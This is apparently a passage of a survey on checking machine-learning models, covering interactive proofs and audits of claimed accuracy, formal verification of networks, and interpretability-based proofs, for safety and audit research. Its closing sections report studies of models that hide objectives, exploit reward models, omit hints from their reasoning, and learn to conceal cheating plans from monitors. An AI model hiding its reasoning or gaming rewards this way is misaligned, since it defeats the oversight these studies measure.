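The buyer saves data when the rule has many cut-offs, for example a different one for each of d types of patient. The seller sends a pair of percentages for each type. Estimating them separately would take about d examples, but the buyer only needs to check whether the whole list is right, and can do this with identity testing, which checks whether a sample fits a fully specified distribution. For a distribution with k outcomes, this takes about √k examples, because the test can count pairs of examples with the same outcome. A sample of m examples contains about m²/2 pairs, so matching pairs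 start to appear when m is near √k.

With 10,000 cut-offs, the buyer needs about 100 examples and training needs about 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε. The buyer needs fewer because the seller helps. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without this help, a buyer needs roughly d examples even to tell whether the class contains a good model. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification and a form of identity testing are closely related beyond this example.

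### Limits on what the buyer can save

According to lecture slides by Shafer (2026), *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a buyer can verify one class of VC dimension d with about √d/ε^2.5 examples, and every class needs at least about √d/ε². Training takes about d/ε² examples. The saving is therefore at most quadratic in d, and the known protocol saves examples only when d is larger than about 1/ε.

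For some classes of models, checking takes almost as many examples as training. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class on about d² inputs, in which every model labels half the inputs 1 and the other half 0. If the right label is always 1, each model is wrong on the half it labels 0, and the best model is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To check that the seller has chosen well, the buyer must learn which inputs are common, and this takes about d examples whatever the seller does. Training takes the same number, up to a logarithmic factor.

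PAC verification can also let the buyer use data that is easier to collect. Some learning algorithms need to choose inputs and ask for their labels, and each label may require a new experiment. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for functions built from a few parities (a parity is whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd) in which only the seller has to obtain labels this way. The buyer runs the learning algorithm and sends its queries to the seller, arranged so that the buyer already knows some of the answers from random examples. The seller can't tell which answers the buyer knows, so it risks being caught if it lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for other classes of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are bits.

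A proof that the seller ran its training program as promised would not replace PAC verification, because the program could have used unrepresentative data or ended at a poor solution. However, each PAC verification protocol depends on the structure of a particular class, and the classes above are much simpler than the set of functions that a large neural network can compute.

### Certificates that any buyer can check

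In an interactive protocol, the seller has to answer each buyer's questions. If the seller takes part only once, other buyers have to trust the first buyer, whose patients may be different from theirs. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the interaction with a certificate that the seller publishes along with the model and that any buyer can check against its own data. If the buyer accepts, the model is valid for that buyer's population with high probability, even if the seller trained it on a different population.

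The method covers algorithms that learn by asking for averages over the population, such as "What fraction of patients over 60 have this shadow?", and that work as long as each answer is accurate to within τ. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can be written in this form. Each question may depend on earlier answers, so an algorithm that keeps querying the same dataset will eventually fit patterns that are there only by chance. Avoiding this takes many examples, and the best methods need about √k/τ² of them to answer k such questions.

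If the algorithm uses no random choices, checking goes as follows:

1. The seller publishes the model and its answers to all k questions.
2. The buyer runs the algorithm with these answers, which determines every question and the final model.
3. The buyer estimates all k averages from its own data and rejects if any published answer is too far off.

The questions don't depend on the buyer's data, so the buyer can use one sample for all of them. The chance of a misleading estimate falls exponentially with the sample size, so about (log k)/τ² examples are enough for all k estimates to be accurate. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14. If τ is 0.01, each answer takes about 7 bits, so the certificate is just under a megabyte.

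The buyer saves data but not computing time, because it has to rerun the whole algorithm. Ngo and Kim also show that certifying a model as nearly the best in its class can require a number of questions at least exponential in √d. A sample of about (log k)/τ² examples is enough to check k questions, but PAC verification needs at least about √d/ε² examples, so when τ is close to ε, log k must be at least proportional to √d. Certificates are more practical when the buyer wants a result that a reasonably fast algorithm can reach.

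Algorithms that make random choices need more care, because a dishonest seller could keep redrawing the choices until they suited it. Ngo and Kim derive the choices by hashing, as Micali did for arguments, so the guarantee holds only against sellers with limited computing power.

### Two competing sellers

A buyer can save far more labels if two sellers are competing for the contract. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a buyer who must choose the better of two models when finding the right answer is expensive. Their example is predicting how proteins interact, where checking a prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. In the hospital's case, the simplest protocol would work like this:

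1. The hospital draws about 1/η² images and sends them to both sellers.
2. Each seller reports the correct label for every image, together with both models' answers.
3. If the reports differ, the hospital picks one disputed item, checks it, and from then on uses only the report that was right about it.
4. The hospital picks the model with fewer errors according to the report.

If one of the sellers is honest, its report is right everywhere, so it wins any dispute. With high probability, the hospital therefore ends up with a model whose error rate is at most η above the better model's. For η = 0.01, the hospital draws about 10,000 images but has its radiologist label at most one. Canetti and colleagues note that with a single untrusted seller, a technique from the work on PAC verification would need about 1/η labelled images that the seller hasn't seen, or 100 here.

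The theory assumes that one seller is honest and makes no mistakes. In practice, an honest seller's radiologists would probably mislabel a few of the 10,000 images. If the hospital checked one of those, it would throw out the honest report and use the dishonest one. Checking several disputed images and using the report that is right about most of them would reduce this risk with only a few extra checks.

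Choosing between two very accurate models is harder. If one model makes two errors per million images and the other makes one, a random sample of practical size will probably show no difference. The hospital would need to look only at images where the models disagree, but these are too rare to find by random sampling. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol where the sellers supply a random sample of such images and the hospital can check that the sample is fair. In the basic case, where all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better one's. The hospital still needs only one expensive check, whereas with a single seller it would have to know the right answer for almost every possible input.

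However, the sellers' work in this second protocol can grow exponentially with the length of the input, so the first protocol is more practical. Canetti and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in general, even when everyone can read both models' code, if certain well-studied problems are as hard as researchers believe.

### Checking one owner's claim about its model

Often only one party has an interest in doing the work, so it has no competitor. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how efficiently an auditor can check a claimed average in this case. It uses proofs of proximity, as do Chen and colleagues' protocols for human judgement. The owner claims that a rate, such as the model's accuracy, is σ. The auditor must be likely to accept if the true rate is within ε_c of σ and likely to reject if it is more than ε_f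 away. In between, the auditor may do either. The tolerance gap is g = ε_f − ε_c.

For example, if the owner claims a rate of 80%, ε_c is 1% and ε_f is 2%, the auditor must accept when the true rate is between 79% and 81%, and reject when it is below 78% or above 82%. The gap g is 0.01.

The simplest protocol is a spot check:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² cases from the population and sends them to the owner.
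2. The owner runs the model on all of them, has people grade the answers, and returns every grade.
3. The auditor rejects if the average grade is too far from σ.
4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the cases at random, grades them itself, and rejects if any grade differs from the owner's.

With g = 0.01 and constants omitted, the owner grades 10,000 cases and the auditor grades 100. If each case takes ten minutes, the auditor spends about 17 hours grading instead of 1,700.

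So few checks are enough because the owner must falsify many grades to change the average noticeably. Suppose the true accuracy is below 78%. With 10,000 cases or more, the sample average will probably be close to the true accuracy, so the owner must report a noticeably higher average to get past step 3. That requires falsifying a share of the grades roughly proportional to g. Each random check then has a chance roughly proportional to g of finding a false grade, so a number of checks proportional to 1/g will probably find one.

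The constants are fairly large. In the published analysis, a sample of about 295,000 cases has a 95% chance of averaging within g/4 of the true rate. To cheat, the owner then has to falsify at least 0.25% of the grades, and 1,200 checks miss all the false grades about 5% of the time. An auditor working alone would need to grade about 74,000 cases, by the same kind of calculation. The auditor therefore grades about 60 times fewer cases than it would alone, while the owner grades four times as many as the auditor would alone.

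Couteau and colleagues also give a protocol in which the owner sends only the total of its grades and then answers a few questions about parts of that total. The owner sends much less, but each side must still grade about the same number of cases.

### Why neither side can do less

Couteau and colleagues prove that these numbers of gradings can't be reduced by more than a constant factor. The argument for the auditor's share starts with a true claim and changes the right grades of a randomly chosen 1.5g of the cases, which makes the claim false. A cheating owner can behave exactly as it would have before the change. The auditor notices only if it grades one of the changed cases, and each check has at most about a 6g chance of hitting one, so the auditor needs a number of checks proportional to 1/g.

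A different argument shows how much grading the owner must do. An auditor could run the honest owner's program as well as its own. If the two programs together needed far fewer than 1/g² gradings, the auditor could estimate the rate without the owner using that few, which is statistically impossible for rates not close to 0 or 1. So if the auditor does far fewer than 1/g² gradings, the owner has to do the rest.

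An honest owner must also accept a small risk of failing the audit because of an unlucky sample. Couteau and colleagues show that a protocol in which an honest owner always passes would require the two sides to grade a fixed fraction of all possible cases.

The auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh cases. Suppose the model is right 79% of the time on one population of patients and 77% on another. If the real population is the second, a cheating owner can behave as if it were the first, inventing any data it needs. The auditor's only evidence about which population is real is its own sample. Telling apart two rates that differ by about 2g takes about 1/g² observations, however many questions the auditor asks the owner.

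In the hospital's case, the owner's help saves a lot if radiologists' time is expensive and images are plentiful, but little if images are hard to get, for example because the disease is rare.

The requirement is weaker for claims near 0 or 1. If an owner claims that its model never gives a harmful answer, an ordinary spot check is enough. The number of cases is then proportional to 1/g, and the auditor doesn't need the owner's help.

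### Generated audit data

The auditor can avoid collecting so many cases if both sides use a public program that generates them from random numbers. A short random seed can then specify the whole audit set of 1/g² cases, and the auditor generates only the 1/g cases it checks. For g = 0.01, that is about 100 cases, ignoring constant factors.

Several auditors can also share an audit set. A public random number that nobody can predict or influence, such as a lottery result, determines the cases, and the owner runs the model on them once. Each auditor then checks about 1/g of the results. The auditors can use the set for many criteria, as long as everyone fixes them in advance. Testing 20 criteria takes less than twice as many cases as testing one, although criteria that require new human judgements still add grading work. With real data, sharing a set would work only if all the auditors trusted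 whoever collected it.

The disadvantage is that the audit certifies behaviour on generated cases, which may differ from real ones. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the two distributions, a rate measured on generated cases is within τ of the real one. But the audit gives no way to find τ, and the possible error is much larger for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the generated cases and τ is 1%, the bound that Couteau and colleagues give allows the error rate within the group to be off by 50 percentage points. This is a serious problem for fairness audits, because generators often represent minorities poorly.

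### When the graders disagree

The spot check rejects if the auditor's grade differs from the owner's on even one case, so an honest owner would often fail if people did the grading. Couteau and colleagues therefore allow the two grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, to differ by any amount on a share ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest. The average difference is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. For yes-or-no grades with γ = 0, κ is the share of cases on which the two sides may disagree.

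The auditor wants to check the average of the owner's grades but can see only its own, and the two averages can differ by up to κ in either direction. In the 80% example with κ = 0.002, a claim the auditor must accept can be up to 1.2 percentage points off when measured by the auditor's grades, and a claim it must reject is more than 1.8 points off. This shrinks the usable gap from 1 point to 0.6, or in general from g to η = g − 2κ.

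The auditor also has to tolerate some mismatches. With κ = 0.002, an honest owner's grades differ from the auditor's on about 0.2% of cases at most, while a false claim forces a mismatch rate of about 0.8% or more. The auditor therefore counts mismatches and accepts if the rate is at most 0.5%. Distinguishing two rates takes more checks than finding a single false grade. The owner now needs about 1/η² gradings and the auditor about g/η². For g = 0.01, with constants omitted, this gives:

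| Disagreement κ | Usable gap η | Graded by the owner | Graded by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.002 | 0.006 | 27,800 | 280 |
| 0.004 | 0.002 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.006 | None | Not possible | Not possible |

With κ = 0.006, a true claim can look 1.6 points off and a false one only 1.4 points off, so the auditor's grades may not distinguish them no matter how many cases it checks. The auditor can run the audit with a larger tolerance gap instead. For g = 0.03, the usable gap is 0.018, with the owner grading about 3,100 cases and the auditor about 93.

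This is a severe restriction in practice. If two radiologists disagree on 5% of images, g has to be larger than 0.10, so the auditor can't distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 75%. Judgements of whether an answer is harmful or culturally appropriate are likely to vary even more. The auditor also has to know an upper bound on κ in advance, because the protocol doesn't check it. Both sides could grade the same trial cases to estimate κ, but a dishonest owner could exaggerate its disagreements to get a more lenient threshold.

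The restriction comes partly from planning for the worst case, in which all the disagreements push the average the same way. If graders' mistakes are random and mostly cancel out, the two averages will be closer than κ implies. Couteau and colleagues also give a variant that ignores differences of up to γ in each case, which helps when scores differ slightly almost everywhere. For γ = 0.1, ρ = 0 and η = 0.01, this variant reduces the auditor's work by a factor of about 20.

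### What this kind of audit can measure

The protocol checks only averages of yes-or-no grades, but many common criteria reduce to a few such averages:

| Criterion | What the auditor checks | Averages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right | 1 |
| Harmlessness or usefulness | Share of answers that graders call harmful or useful | 1 |
| Average rating | Share of cases where the rating reaches a randomly chosen threshold | 1 |
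| Average robustness | Share of inputs whose answer changes after a random small alteration | 1 |
| Calibration at one score | Whether events the model gives a probability of 70%, say, happen 70% of the time | 2 |
| Statistical parity | Whether two groups get positive predictions equally often | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | The same comparison, among people whose correct label is positive | 4 |
| Equalized odds | The same comparison, separately for people with positive and negative labels | 8 |

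The fairness criteria need more averages because they compare rates within groups. A group's rate of positive predictions is the share of all people who are in the group and get a positive prediction, divided by the share who are in the group. For a small group, an error in either share greatly changes the ratio. If the group is 5% of the population and the auditor wants to know its rate to within 0.01, each share has to be accurate to roughly 0.0005. The auditor has to grade about 2,000 cases instead of 100, unless it can draw cases directly from the group.

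All these criteria describe typical behaviour. A model can pass the robustness audit even if a particular small alteration always causes an error, as long as random sampling rarely produces that alteration. As with accuracy, someone has to choose the criterion and supply reliable labels. The proof certifies the resulting number, which may not measure what the public cares about.

### Fixing the model before choosing the data

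The calculations above all assume that the owner can't adapt the model to the audit cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an audit can fail otherwise. In the schemes it examined, an owner uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret model meets some standard on an audit dataset. By manipulating the training data, an owner could obtain a certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that was right less than 30% of the time on fresh cases from the same distribution.

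The cryptography worked correctly in these attacks, since the model was over 99% accurate on the audit dataset. Chance can't explain the difference. If a model is right 30% of the time, the probability that it scores 99% on 1,000 new cases drawn at random after the model is fixed is below 10^−400. This calculation requires the cases to be independent of the model, and the attack removes that independence. Luck and colleagues found that most of the schemes they reviewed certify behaviour on one fixed dataset and don't ensure that the result carries over to new data. They propose stricter security definitions and a general protocol that they prove satisfies them.

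The lesson is that the owner must be bound to the model before anyone chooses the audit data. The protocol by Couteau and colleagues assumes this too, and gives no guarantee if the owner can change the model after learning the cases. With generated data, a safe order would be:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the model, and the parties fix the generator, the criteria, the tolerances and the rule for turning a public random number into audit cases.
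2. The random number appears and determines the cases.
3. The owner runs the committed model and sends its results.
4. The auditor uses new, private random numbers to choose which results to check.

The auditor can't reuse the public number in step 4, because the owner would then know which results it could falsify without being caught. With real data, the hospital should collect its images after the owner has committed to the model, or at least keep them secret until then. A public benchmark doesn't meet this condition if the model was trained after the benchmark's release, because the developer could have trained it on the questions.

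The commitment also ties the certificate to one set of weights, so even a slight update to the model requires a new audit.

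## Inspecting the model: formal bounds and interpretability

An audit that only queries a model can miss rare errors. Someone who can read the weights can try to rule out such errors for every input in a region at once, since the weights determine the output even for inputs nobody has tried. They can also investigate why the model gives its outputs. Queries alone may not show this, because two models can agree on every test case but compute their answers differently.

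### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as showing that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For the hospital's model, the inputs might be all images that differ from a given X-ray by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and the unsafe outputs might be any diagnosis different from the one the model gives for the original. A proof would show that the model gives the same diagnosis for all these images, but that diagnosis could be wrong.

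Some specifications cover much larger regions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It proves, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network has only five inputs and 300 hidden units, but earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units in a single layer.

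### Why exact verification is hard

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the verifier fixes which units are active, meaning that their sums are positive, the whole network becomes linear and standard methods can check it quickly. But n units have 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Katz and colleagues' program considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to, and in practice it can ignore many units.

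They also argue that verification is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on all networks. The question is whether some input in the region gives an unsafe output. A short proof that one exists is the input itself, which anyone can check by running the network. To show that the question is as hard as any in NP, they turn a logical formula into a network. They treat "not" as in arithmetization, and the other steps are:

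- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is.
- The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the total n.

Real inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs an extra part that detects them. The one in the paper doesn't work as printed, because it accepts x = 1/2. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) works, because on the interval from 0 to 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

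A prover can therefore demonstrate a violation by sending one input, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every property that holds. The same is true of proving that a formula has no solutions.

### Trading completeness for speed

Most verifiers for larger networks calculate bounds instead of exact outputs. Take a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Its output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier could try to prove this in three ways:

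1. It can track only the range of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This is true but too weak.
2. It can split the region at x = 0. On each half, one unit is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
3. It can bound each unit by a straight line. On this region, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the lines, x cancels and leaves exactly 1.

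The first method fails because it ignores that the two units can't both be large. The third method needs no splitting here because the lines keep track of how both units depend on x.

All three methods are sound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the calculated set contains every output the network can produce, so if the whole set is safe, so is the network. But bounding alone is incomplete, because a loose bound can fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting the region, or the states of the units, until the bounds are tight enough. In the worst case this again takes exponential time, so a verifier with a time limit will sometimes give no answer.

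### What verifiers could handle in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools on standard problems. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

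The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems for it range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across all 150,528 input values. The benchmark designed to test transformers, the type of network behind language models, used two transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Qwen2.5-32B, whose inference Solberg's system can prove, has more than 200 times as many parameters as the image classifier.

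A language benchmark in the competition gets around this limit by having the verifier check only a small classifier. A large model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The property covers a box around the lists for known paraphrases of a sentence. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and then the proof doesn't apply to it.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems involving six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% timed out. One of these networks classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% as staying correctly classified when every colour value could change by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255,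 the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A sound method can still have an unsound implementation. The competition, which counts a claimed violation without a valid counterexample as a wrong result, recorded 1 wrong result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. These figures probably miss some errors, since a false claim that a property holds is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding is another risk, because many verifiers treat the network as using exact real numbers when it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

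Ladner and colleagues say that, in the longer term, tools should supply a proof when they claim that a property holds. A user could then check the proof with a small trusted program like Lean's kernel instead of trusting the tool.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most verification research concerns small regions around particular inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network uses. The paper's idea is that someone who understands this algorithm should be able to prove that it works without trying every input.

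Gross and colleagues studied a task called Max-of-K, mostly with K = 4. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Its only layer has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. They trained 151 models from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The models solve the task with an attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number rises by 1, its weight relative to the others grows by a factor of about 3.4. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the single 50 gets about 53% of the weight. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

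Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and calculates a number b, and a theorem that b is at most the true accuracy for any weights of this architecture. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation as inputs. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be weak.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

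Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. The simplest runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, and finds its exact accuracy.

A second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one, and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 260,000) such combinations, and for each the proof assumes the worst-case order.

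The other 100 strategies avoid going through all triples. For example, numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. The table gives the average proven accuracy across the 151 models for some of the strategies:

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
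| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through triples | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Simplify the direct path, with a crude error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The second strategy takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses under five percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second and loses another 25 points. The strategies after the third differ in how the number of operations would grow for larger models, but at this size they all need about the same number. For comparison, a program that always answered 63 would be right on 6.1% of inputs.

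The averaging trick shows how understanding a model can tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of y + (10 − y), with y between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but minimizing the two terms separately gives a bound of 0, because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. Someone who knows that the second term depends mainly on y can move its average for each y into the first term before minimizing, which raises the bound to 10.

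Gross and colleagues also found that bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Several of the proof strategies assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size. Among proofs of the same length, those for models that came closer to meeting this assumption generally gave higher bounds. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, though, the fit explained only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

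Average accuracy is much easier to estimate by sampling. Proofs would be more useful for error rates too small to measure this way, such as one failure in a billion inputs. The compact proofs are far from guaranteeing such a low rate, since even the 95.3% bound allows errors on nearly one input in twenty.

### Why unexplained noise weakens the proof

An explanation of a trained network always leaves something out. In the Max-of-K models, the scores that determine attention come from multiplying four matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for almost all of the product. The rest looks like noise and has little effect. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately to save time, it has to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees only a trivial level of accuracy.

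Errors in real networks tend to cancel. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs can only guarantee that the sum is at most 1. The gap between the proven bound and the actual error can also grow with each layer. If each layer can magnify earlier errors by up to a factor of 3 and adds a new error of 0.01, the worst-case error after ten layers is about 295, even if the actual error stays tiny.

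A proof could avoid this by showing why the errors cancel, but there may be no short explanation. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. These estimates might scale better, but they would not be sound if someone had designed the model so that its errors add up.

### Attempts to scale compact proofs

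Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a component that adds numbers modulo a fixed number and finds that it approximates an integral. The paper aims to compute a bound on the component's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every input. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed explanation of networks that compute group operations gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

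In all these cases, people had to write the proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. The proof follows the features through the model and adds up the errors. In principle this works for any model with a crosscoder.

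The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound was vacuous for the full model, but not within a single layer of a certain type. Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron at once. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80%, but made the crosscoder's description of the activations about 20% less accurate. The penalty may help future proofs, but nobody has yet produced a useful compact proof for a complete language model.

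### Which explanations are hard to find or check

Complexity theory also sets limits on simpler explanations. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer several questions about a single decision by a model with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan application. A set of the applicant's answers is a sufficient reason if the model rejects everyone who gives those answers, whatever else they say. The table shows how hard these questions are for a single threshold unit, a decision diagram (a generalization of a decision tree) and a ReLU network. "Easy" means that an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time.

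| Question | Threshold unit | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Could changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| How many ways of completing a partial application lead to approval? | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |

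For a ReLU network, checking a sufficient reason is a form of the verification problem. One approved applicant with the same answers refutes the reason, but confirming it means showing that no such applicant could exist. Finding a small sufficient reason is harder still, because it requires searching for a set of answers that works for every setting of the others. Even with instant solutions to any problem in NP, a program probably couldn't do this quickly. If someone instead proposes a change to the answers that would change the decision, anyone can check it by running the model once.

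Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham reached similar conclusions in 2024 about circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. For a single input, one can check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every input, even checking it is hard. Many of these problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

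Less ambitious goals can be easy. One can fix an order for removing neurons and use binary search to find a point where the next removal breaks the behaviour. The circuit left at that point works and has at least one essential neuron, though it may also contain many unnecessary ones.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits that provably match the model over a continuous region of inputs. It describes most other circuit-finding methods as heuristic and notes that a small change to the input can make a circuit stop matching the model.

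### Explanations with completeness and soundness

Wäldchen and colleagues propose making an explanation part of a proof system. In their Merlin-Arthur classifiers, a classifier called Arthur sees only a small part of each input. One prover, Merlin, selects a part that should lead Arthur to the right class. Another, Morgana, tries to select a part that leads Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who made the selection and can answer "don't know". The system has two measured properties:

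- Completeness: with Merlin, Arthur names the right class on all but a small share of inputs.
- Soundness: with Morgana, Arthur names a wrong class on at most a small share of inputs.

If there were no Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code, like the cooperating networks in the stress test by Anil and colleagues. Merlin might show the top left corner of every X-ray from a sick patient and the top right corner of every X-ray from a healthy one. Arthur would always be right, but a doctor would learn nothing from the corners. This code fails the soundness test because Morgana can show Arthur the top left corner of a healthy patient's X-ray.

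Even then, the selected parts are only guaranteed to be real evidence for the class under a further assumption. Suppose there are 100 possible findings, and each sick patient's X-ray shows exactly one of them, with all 100 equally common. One percent of healthy patients' X-rays show all 100. If Arthur answers "sick" whenever he sees a finding, Merlin always succeeds and Morgana fools him on only 1% of healthy patients. But each finding appears in 1% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, so by itself it is not evidence for either diagnosis. The theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues therefore includes a measure of how much the findings cluster in the same few patients within one class.

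Soundness here is an average over inputs, and measuring it requires a Morgana that finds the misleading parts when they exist. The explanation also applies only to Arthur, not to a model already trained another way. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that researchers have tried the method only on very simple problems.

### What ordinary interpretability evidence supports

Most interpretability research provides experimental evidence rather than a proof or a bound. A researcher finds a pattern of activity in the model that seems to represent something, changes it, and watches how the outputs change. This can be good evidence that the pattern affects the model's behaviour on the inputs tested, but it doesn't show that the model behaves the same way on other inputs, or that no other mechanism has the same effect.

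Researchers can test such methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know about it to look for problems. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used to train chatbots, then gave it to four teams. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. However, the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

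*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. An automated investigator tried to find the behaviours using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query the model. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator.

Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a rate measured on planted faults may not apply to faults that arise naturally. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, it is possible to plant behaviours that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to all the weights.

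Inspection does have an important advantage over proofs, because nobody has to write a specification first. A self-proving model can prove only the kind of claim its verifier was built to check, and a statistical audit measures only the criteria its designers chose. But the teams in the 2025 study found an objective that no one had told them to look for. Once researchers suspect a fault, they can design ordinary tests for it, so the finding doesn't have to rest on an interpretation of the model's internals. Confirming the fault may be easy even when finding it was hard, as with factoring a large number.

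### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misconduct. This requires no access to the weights, takes little work, and can also reveal problems that nobody specified in advance. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

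Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide them and kept cheating. Even without such a penalty, a monitor that works on one model may work less well on the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A developer who relies on this check therefore has to measure monitorability again for each new model.

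## Verifier cost and soundness compared

These approaches certify different claims and require different people to do the work, so no single measure ranks them. In the table, g is an audit's tolerance gap and ε is the share of wrong expert answers that a computation tolerates.

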